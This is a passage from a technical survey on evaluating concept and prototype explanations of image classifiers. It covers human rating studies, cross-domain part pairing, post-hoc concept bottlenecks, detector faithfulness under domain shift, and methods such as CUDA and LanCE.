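In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested whether people can distinguish a concept from others in the same class. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts images along visible outlines with a segmentation model, then groups the pieces into concepts. The 41 participants saw an image with one highlighted region and five candidate concepts, each illustrated with examples. They chose which concept the region belonged to, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

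| Method | Regions assigned correctly | Concepts recognised | Similarity of names, same concept | Similarity of names, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The last two columns compare the descriptions as word vectors, and higher numbers mean closer meanings. Participants recognised about half of MCD's concepts but could barely tell them apart, a problem that asking only "Do you recognise this?" would have missed. Their descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept. Grobrügge and colleagues found that many of MCD's concepts within a class looked alike.

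The absolute scores are probably too high. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which removes some unlucky or confused people as well as careless ones. Participants could also choose up to three candidates. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right concept, someone who picked three at random would score 60% on average. The comparison between methods is more reliable because each participant rated all three methods.

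Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew 200 of FaCT's concepts at random, half from an early layer and half from a late one. They added 60 channels from a network without the concept layer as a baseline. Their 38 volunteers saw ten images for each concept and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the images showed one understandable thing. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels.

Some volunteers saw a concept with the relevant pixels highlighted, and others saw the same images without highlighting. On average, highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Each group had only about four people, so some of these scores were probably low by chance and would have risen with new raters even without highlighting.

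Highlighting can also keep people from naming the wrong concept. The volunteers' instructions included a set of images that all contained black, but the highlighting covered only some of the black areas, so "black" couldn't be the concept. People who see ten motorcycles without highlighting will probably name the concept "motorcycle", whichever part the network responded to.

### Believing wrong predictions

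An explanation should make people more willing to accept correct predictions than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues tested this in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. The studies covered two prototype models and two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. In the *agreement task*, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction task*, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

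| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The figures in the last column are for images that the model had classified correctly.

With ProtoPNet, participants believed 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.4. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, learning that a user found its explanation convincing would raise the probability that the prediction is correct only to about 85% for ProtoPNet and 81% for ProtoTree.

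Participants also differed greatly. On ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, their average accuracy was 46.4%, with a standard deviation of 35.9 points, so some believed nearly all of these predictions and others very few.

Kim and colleagues attribute participants' trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The agreement task can't distinguish this bias from a general habit of answering "correct", because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Either way, a user's confidence is a poor test of whether the parts correspond.

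The distinction task reduces the problem by making people compare explanations, but Kim and colleagues didn't run it on the two prototype models' wrong predictions. With GradCAM, participants' accuracy fell from 71.2% on images the model had classified correctly to 26.4%, close to guessing, on images it had misclassified.

People also misjudge how much they have understood. Across the studies, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered this to 3.5 when they saw their scores. They still valued explanations, and on average wanted a model without them to be 6.2% more accurate than one with them before using it for low-risk decisions, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

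### Predicting the classifier's output

In the study by Davoodi and colleagues, people guessed ProtoPNet's output correctly for 96.0% of images. In *HIVE*, by Kim and colleagues, participants picked the correct class out of four for only 54.5%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study displayed. Kim and colleagues hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores, whereas Davoodi and colleagues showed the ten strongest prototypes with their relative confidence and a number for each prototype's class. If eight of the ten had the number 17, a worker could answer "17" without looking at the pictures.

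Davoodi and colleagues argue that people should see the same information the model uses. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can follow the model's final calculation, but not whether the matched patches make sense. Replacing the pictures with blank squares would show how much the patches contributed. The study also included only images for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool, they were enough for only 12% of decisions on the bird dataset.

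Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, prevented such shortcuts by removing the explanation before the test. Participants studied five images together with the model's predictions and, in some groups, heatmaps that marked the important pixels. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the procedure twice with new examples. The measure of usefulness is:

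usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

As a control, another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching regions but did not depend on the model, to check whether any heatmap helps just by making people pay more attention. The research involved 1,150 participants, and the analysis of each of the three datasets included about 240 of them.

One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations and 61.4% for the control group. Half of the examples were misclassified, so knowing the animals was little help in predicting the output. For a classifier of two families of leaves, the best explanation methods raised people's accuracy by about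 13%. For one of kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. The highlighted regions of the two foxes looked very similar, so their locations revealed little about the model's rule. Pairing parts could have the same weakness. A box around a wheel doesn't help someone predict whether the classifier will choose "motorcycle" or "bicycle" unless they can tell which property of the wheel matters.

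### The evidence in the cross-domain papers

The papers that introduced cross-domain part pairing rely on much weaker evidence about what people would see. *Explainable Supervised Domain Adaptation*, which introduced XSDA-Net, has no human study. It shows explanations for eight correctly classified images, with the top three prototype pairs for each, and for a few misclassified ones, but gives no rule for choosing them. It concludes that training has aligned the body parts because the paired parts look alike. Both of its domains consist of animal photographs, so the pairs would be easier to match than pairs of renderings and photographs.

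Xiao and colleagues don't report a human study either. Their pictures of flowers and sinks show three prototypes per class and three target patches per prototype, for a total of 18 patches from only 6 of the 650 prototypes. Xiao and colleagues marked the mismatches themselves and knew how accurate the model was on each class, so the judgement wasn't blind.

Gao and colleagues also use only pictures to support their claim of shared meaning. The pictures published by Sinha and colleagues have no boxes, so raters couldn't use them to check whether two regions match.

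Selected pictures can show that matching pairs exist, but not how common they are. If only 30% of pairs matched, someone looking through 100 would still find about 30 to publish.

### A design for rating cross-domain pairs

The following design is a proposal, not a published protocol. It combines the lessons of these studies and uses Xiao and colleagues' prototypes as an example.

1. Draw 300 of the 650 prototypes at random. For each, draw a random target image of the same class, whether or not the classifier labelled it correctly.
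2. Add 150 decoy pairs, in which the target region shows the wrong part of the right object, such as a motorcycle's seat next to a rendered wheel. Also add 150 pairs that a separate person has confirmed as true matches.
3. Outline the regions in the same style throughout and mix all the pairs. Hide the method, class names, predictions and similarity scores.
4. Have three people judge each pair independently as "same part", "different parts" or "can't tell".
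5. Exclude careless raters by a rule fixed in advance and based only on practice questions.

The decoys are necessary because two motorcycles look related whichever parts are being compared. A rater who looks only at the objects will accept real and decoy pairs equally often, so the acceptance rate for decoys is the chance level. Suppose raters accept 62% of the model's pairs, 10% of the decoys and 90% of the true matches. Using the earlier correction for a matching model's errors, the estimated share of good pairs is (0.62 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 65%. If raters accepted 55% of the decoys instead, the estimate would be only 20%.

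Raters can also agree by chance, so a researcher should report κ, as when comparing two classifiers. If two people each answer "same part" for 80% of pairs and agree with each other on 84% of pairs, κ is only 0.5. Reporting κ separately for the model's pairs would show whether raters agree on the difficult cases as well as the obvious decoys.

With 300 pairs, the 62% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Extra raters make the judgement of each pair more reliable, but they don't replace extra pairs. Having three raters judge each of the 600 pairs requires 1,800 judgements. At ten seconds per judgement and the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, this would cost about $60 before platform fees, which is too little to justify relying on selected figures instead.

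The same raters should also judge pairs within the source domain. If they accepted 68% of pairs within the source and 65% across domains, most of the mismatches would come from the prototypes themselves. If they accepted 95% within the source and 65% across domains, that would suggest the change of domain was responsible. Separate results for correctly and wrongly classified images would show whether parts can fail to correspond even when the prediction is right.

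As an additional check, one group could name the concept from highlighted renderings and another from highlighted photographs. Neither group would see a rendering paired with a photograph, so seeing a wheel in one couldn't influence how people interpret the other. If one group wrote "wheel" and the other "lamp", the concept would have changed meaning between the renderings and the photographs.

To test whether the explanations are useful, a researcher could adapt the experiment by Colin and colleagues. Participants would study renderings with explanations, then predict the classifier's output for photographs without them, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Comparison groups would study the same renderings with no explanations or with randomly placed boxes. If the real explanations helped people predict the output for new renderings but not for photographs, what people learned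 from them wouldn't carry over to the target domain.

### What people can't judge from the pictures

Raters can confirm that two patches both show wheels, but not that the classifier used the wheels. If a researcher set the wheel prototype's weight to zero, the boxes marking the patches would stay where they are and the raters would give the same answers.

The results for HU-MCD and MCD show how much human ratings and faithfulness can differ. Participants assigned regions to HU-MCD's concepts more than twice as accurately as to MCD's. But in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, which used a different dataset, the two methods had fairly similar distribution errors. Colin and colleagues also found that deletion scores didn't predict which heatmaps were useful to people, so human studies and faithfulness tests can't replace each other.

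A study's instructions can also lead people to reject a faithful explanation. Davoodi and colleagues told workers that a good patch contains only identifying parts of the subject. By that standard, a patch of snow is a bad explanation for "husky", and so is XSDA-Net's patch of water for a duck. But the classifier in the husky experiment did use the background, which is why heatmaps helped people predict its output.

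Elhadri and colleagues describe methods that use human judgements to improve explanations, either by removing prototypes after people inspect them or by retraining prototypes with a model of human preferences. The effect of removing a prototype depends on whether the classifier uses it. Removing a background prototype from ProtoPNet changes the classifier, because the prototype is part of its calculation. If the prototypes only explain a frozen network, removing the one for water hides the network's reliance on water without changing that reliance.

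## Concept detectors trained on other images than the ones explained

Some methods avoid unnamed patches by starting from a list of words, such as "wheel", "headlamp" and "striped wing", and training a detector for each. Training the "striped wing" detector requires images labelled for striped wings, and the classifier's own training images rarely have such labels. Labelling images for concepts is expensive and subjective, as Kumar and Ahuja point out, so researchers often use labelled images from another collection. A common choice is Broden, which combines four image collections and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, textures and scenes.

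Using a detector that learned "striped wing" from one image collection to explain decisions about another introduces a domain shift, even if the classifier handles only one kind of image. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that this kind of detector can find only concepts that someone has already defined, so it won't reveal an unexpected feature.

### Building a bottleneck from named concepts

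A concept bottleneck model, such as the one Shi and colleagues tested, might detect "black eyes" and "solid belly" in a photograph and use these concepts to classify the bird as a sooty albatross. Training such a model normally requires concept labels for the task's own images.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids this requirement by adding detectors to a trained network:

image → frozen network f → concept detectors π → concept scores → new classifier h → class

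Training changes only π and h. Each detector is usually a direction in the network's feature space, like a concept activation vector. Its training labels come either from a separate dataset such as Broden or from a vision-language model that labels the task images automatically. Since h replaces the network's own final layer, this produces a new classifier, whose explanations may not apply to the original one.

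Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine whether the detectors find the concepts they are named after. They call the detectors faithful if their settings minimise the expected error:

expected error = average of loss(π(f(x)), c) over the task's images

Here x is an image and c lists the concepts it actually contains. Faithfulness in this sense depends on whether the detectors are right about the image, so a detector that finds every headlamp is faithful even if the classifier ignores headlamps.

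### Random concepts and high accuracy

To test whether class accuracy is evidence of good concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept detectors with random directions and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added more random directions. Bottlenecks with real concept names were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

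Suppose, for example, that the network represents an image with two features, a₁ and a₂, and the random concepts are c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂. The final classifier can recover the features, since a₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/2 and a₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/2, and then classify the image as the original network did. Calling c₁ "wheel" and c₂ "seat" would not change the accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the features occupy an m-dimensional subspace, m random directions are enough to reproduce the original predictions exactly.

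### Concept images near to and far from the task

They then measured the detectors directly on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to classify images of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. They trained the detectors on four sets of images in turn, which used the same concept names but looked increasingly different from the task images.

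The table compares two final classifiers. One learned from the detectors' scores, so it could compensate for bad detectors. The other applied the correct definition of each class, so it needed each score to measure the concept it was named after.

| Images used to train the detectors | Detector accuracy on those images | Detector accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct definitions |
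|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The learned classifier was always right, so the problem didn't show in its accuracy. It wouldn't have shown in a test of the pattern-trained detectors on abstract patterns either, since they were 98% accurate on those. It showed only in the classifier with correct definitions, whose accuracy fell to 21%.

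Detector accuracy can also be misleading. Thirty-six classes could be all the combinations of four, three and three attribute values. Each image would then contain three of ten concepts, and a detector that always output "absent" would be right 70% of the time. The detectors trained on images in which every object shared the concept may have done this. Their directions were almost identical to the correct ones (cosine similarity 0.97), and their scores could still be used to predict the class with 99% accuracy. The threshold was probably at fault, because several striped objects probably produce a stronger response than one.

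### Predicting the damage without concept labels

A researcher who borrows detectors usually has no concept labels for the task images, so they can't fill in such a table. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore estimate the risk with the theorem that motivated DANN, treating the concept images as the source and the task images as the target. In their version, the bound on the task error includes half the divergence between the two sets. They estimate this divergence by training a linear classifier to distinguish the sets. If it misclassifies a share ε of the images, the divergence is about 2 × (1 − 2ε).

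With ε = 0.1, the divergence is 1.6 and adds 0.8 to the bound. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees almost nothing, but the estimated divergence could still be used to rank possible concept sets. Its correlation with the detectors' loss of accuracy between image sets was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 between Broden and the CUB bird photographs.

The bird result is weaker than it seems because two collections give only four combinations of training and test set, and two of these pair a collection with itself. If the correlation was calculated from the four averages, it would have to reach 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

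The training set-up also favours a high correlation. To imitate a user without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues took images with the concept from one collection and images without it from the other. A "beak" detector could then succeed in training just by distinguishing Broden images from CUB images. The easier the collections are to distinguish, the more likely the detector is to learn this shortcut, so its error would rise with the estimated divergence.

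They treat the theorem's last term, the error that no single detector can avoid across both collections, as negligible because "striped" means the same thing in each. But DANN can still leave wheels mismatched with headlamps in feature space, and the divergence estimate won't show this.

### When automatic labels are wrong in a pattern

Labelling the task images automatically removes the shift between collections but introduces labelling errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the size of these errors matters less than their pattern. Training on imperfect labels still yields the best detectors if, for every concept and every network feature:

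average of (automatic label − true label) × feature = 0

If a labeller marks "boat" whenever it finds water, its errors coincide with the network's water features, and the detector learns to detect water. If the labeller instead flips a random 25% of correct labels, boats are labelled "boat" 75% of the time and other images 25% of the time. A detector that learns these rates still scores boats above 50% and other images below. Random flips technically violate the condition, because they lower the average label for boats and raise it for other images, but boats still have the higher average.

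| Source of labels | Detector accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, had difficulty detecting the concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to its training on natural images, which look nothing like geometric shapes on a white background. Its 85% accuracy probably comes largely from correct "absent" answers, which don't help to identify a red striped square.

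They suggest ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features. Grounding DINO had the weakest correlation and so ranked best, at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. But Grounding DINO also produced by far the worst result with correct definitions, so this correlation shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a labeller.

### One network, two collections, two explanations

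The choice of concept images can also change the explanation of a network when the network itself stays the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. For the class "hockey arena", the leading concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The researchers also used each dataset to name the same 123 neurons, and 60 of them received very different names. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

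Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept vectors for the same 32 concepts on each collection separately. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although both usually detected the concept well in their own collection. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections explain the low similarity. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

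A low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the changed names, because very different directions can separate the same images. On Elements, the detectors trained with random label noise were 98% accurate, yet their average similarity to the reference directions was 0.02.

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a further doubt about whether a network uses the concepts in its explanations. If "bed" is harder to learn than "bedroom", the network is unlikely to recognise bedrooms by first recognising beds. On a precision score adjusted for how common each category is, the median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The comparison may make the concepts look harder to learn than they are, since all the scene classifier's layers were trained on scenes, while the concept detectors could use only frozen features.

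They recommend choosing concept images that resemble the classifier's training images and using no more than 32 concepts. In their study of 125 people, participants identified 71.7% of the concepts in an image when choosing from a list of eight, and 56.8% when choosing from 32. With fewer concepts, a bottleneck is also less able to reconstruct the original features from meaningless scores.

Even an accurate detector may have learned something other than its concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes a test of this using a horse detector. The researchers collected images without horses that the detector wrongly flagged, then trained a second detector to recognise those false alarms without showing it any horses. Across 148 concepts, detectors trained on false alarms identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary detectors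 and 50% for guessing.

A detector can therefore get most of its accuracy above chance from whatever the false alarms have in common, perhaps grass or fences. The directions of the paired detectors had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Part of that similarity arises because the ordinary detector selected the false alarms. Still, a horse detector that depends on grass may well fail on sketches of horses without a background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking where in the image a detector responds, in addition to how often it is right.

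### Aligning concepts that are not equally common

CUDA, a framework that Xu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, adapts its concept detectors to the target domain during training instead of using detectors that are already trained. Only the source images have class and concept labels.

For each concept i, CUDA's encoder computes one vector for "present", vᵢ⁺, and one for "absent", vᵢ⁻. It mixes them according to the estimated probability pᵢ that the concept is present:

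vᵢ = pᵢ × vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) × vᵢ⁻

A label predictor chooses the class from these mixed vectors. As in DANN, the encoder is trained against a domain classifier, which here takes the concept vectors as input. The source concept labels keep "brown" tied to brown birds in the source domain, whereas unnamed part prototypes have no such labels.

Complete alignment would make every concept equally common in both domains. In an example from Xu and colleagues, brown is the primary colour of 19% of birds in the source and 17% in the target. With 1,000 images in each domain, an accurate detector would flag 190 source birds and 170 target birds. If training forces the rates to be equal and the detector stays accurate on the source, it has to flag 190 target birds, at least 20 of which aren't brown. If it flagged 180 in each domain, it would still miss at least ten brown birds in the source and wrongly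 flag at least ten birds in the target.

Forcing a detector to flag a concept at the same rate in both domains does more damage the more the domains really differ. If the two domains were Pascal and ADE20k, keeping "dog" at 12% in both would mean flagging 120 of 1,000 ADE20k images, and at most five would contain a dog. Equal rates also don't show that a detector is right, because it could flag the correct number of images for "bird" but choose the wrong images.

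CUDA therefore caps the encoder's reward for confusing the domain classifier:

relaxed loss = min(domain classifier's loss, τ)

A domain classifier that can only guess has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. With τ at 0.5, raising the loss above 0.5 doesn't improve the encoder's objective, so some differences between the domains can remain. Xu and colleagues' theorem states that the remaining Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 − τ, or 0.193 here, but this is an upper limit, because the loss also reaches 0.5 when the divergence is smaller.

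The cap is loose and does not distinguish real differences from errors. A concept with rates of 19% and 17% produces a divergence of only about 0.0003, so a limit of 0.193 allows much larger differences of either kind. In five of the nine tasks, Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.7, which is above log 2, so by their own theory those tasks had no relaxation.

The table gives accuracy on the target domain for CUDA and for an ordinary concept bottleneck without adaptation. In Waterbirds, the source images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the target images swap the backgrounds. Waterbirds-2 has two classes and Waterbirds-200 has 200 species. In the other tasks, the source and target are different digit datasets, with concepts such as "ring" and "arc".

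| Task | Concepts, ordinary bottleneck | Concepts, CUDA | Classes, ordinary bottleneck | Classes, CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2 | 93.6% | 94.6% | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds-200 | 93.5% | 95.2% | 63.9% | 75.9% |
| CUB to Waterbirds | 93.4% | 94.6% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 86.3% | 98.5% | 49.7% | 95.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 89.6% | 95.2% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| MNIST to USPS | 90.7% | 98.8% | 61.8% | 96.0% |

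On Waterbirds-2, class accuracy rose by 18 points and concept accuracy by only one, so better concept detection is unlikely to explain most of the gain in class accuracy. CUDA predicts the class from whole vectors, which can carry information beyond whether each concept is present. Adaptation may have removed traces of the background from these vectors.

A model can also have high concept accuracy while detecting rare concepts poorly. In a separate test on photographs of skin conditions, the ordinary bottleneck reached about 94% concept accuracy on one task but an F1 score of 52%. The F1 score penalises both missed concepts and false alarms.

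Xu and colleagues also attached a concept layer to an existing adaptation method. On the three bird tasks, the resulting model's concept accuracy was between 85.4% and 88.2%, well below that of the bottleneck without adaptation. Adapting a network to a new domain can therefore make its concept predictions less accurate. The bird tasks mostly change the background, and Xu and colleagues leave other kinds of domain shift to future work, so the results are little evidence about moving from renderings to photographs.

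### Reducing the influence of domain-specific concepts

A concept can be correct in both domains and still be a bad basis for classification in one. "Red" and "round" help identify photographed apples, but a pencil sketch of an apple is usually round and not red. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, try to reduce a classifier's reliance on concepts like "red" without using any target images.

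Their method, LanCE, works with bottlenecks that use CLIP to measure how well an image matches the text of each concept. It estimates the effect of a new domain from text alone, by subtracting CLIP's vector for "a photo of an apple" from its vector for "a sketch of an apple". Comparing the difference with each concept's text vector gives a simulated change in that concept's strength. Training then adds a penalty:

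penalty = average of |Σₖ weight of concept k × simulated change in concept k|

The average covers all classes and 200 domain descriptions written by GPT-3.5. If "red" weakens in sketches while "round" stays the same, the classifier can lower the penalty by giving "red" less weight.

It can also lower the penalty by letting changes cancel. Suppose that in sketches "red" falls by 0.4 and "black outline" rises by 0.4. With a weight of 1 on each, the changes sum to zero and there is no penalty, even though both concepts depend on the domain. Using 200 descriptions makes this harder, because the same weights have to balance many different changes.

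The penalty improved the accuracy of LaBo, a bottleneck whose concepts come from a language model, on domains other than the training photographs in all four single-domain tests. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.6% on paintings of birds and from 74.6% to 80.0% on sculptures of animals. On photographs, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

Some descriptions named the test domain or something close to it, such as "sculpture" and "statue". When Zeng and colleagues used only unrelated descriptions, the average gain across the four tests fell from 4.3 to 2.0 points. The method therefore works better when someone can anticipate the new domain.

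As evidence about the concepts themselves, they show examples in which "red" and similar concepts drop out of the five with the largest weights. They don't measure whether CLIP's score for "round" still detects roundness in a sketch. The penalty changes the final classifier, so the new explanation describes a classifier that relies less on colour rather than correcting an explanation of the old one.

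### Accurate, aligned and used

A user who sees the word "headlamp" in an explanation could take it to mean that the detector finds headlamps in the target domain, that it responds to the same thing in both domains, or that the classifier's decision depends on headlamps. Each needs its own evidence:

- *Accuracy on the target* requires concept labels for target images.
- *Alignment* requires a check in both domains that the detector responds to the same part. A detector that responds to wheels in both is aligned, but it is inaccurate if its name is "headlamp".
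- *Dependence* requires an ablation test.

Suppose a headlamp detector is accurate and aligned, finding 95% of headlamps in both renderings and photographs and rarely responding to anything else. But the classifier recognises motorcycles by their wheels, frames and seats, so removing the headlamp direction from its features leaves the motorcycle score at 6 in both domains. "Headlamp" therefore doesn't belong in the explanation, even though the detector works well.

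Real networks also contain information they don't use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions, then added a circular microscope border to images and tested the network on them. The network had never seen the border in training, so it couldn't have learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. Its early layers still encoded the border because it was in the picture, but the later layers filtered it out.

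Rane and colleagues then added the border to more and more of the melanoma test images, raising its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.94. The network stayed the same, but a standard linear detector assigned the border a growing share of the total importance, up to 12%. Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It put the border's share below 1% in the last two layers. For a network trained with the border on 40% of melanoma images, the share ICON measured was large all the way to the output.

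Building the concepts into a bottleneck also doesn't settle whether the classifier's decisions depend on them. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained detectors on the task's own images, the detectors made no errors on Elements. The learned classifier still scored 0.56 on a measure of leakage, where zero means that it uses nothing in the concept scores beyond the concepts themselves. Its decisions depended on the "striped" score, but partly on information in that score unrelated to stripes.
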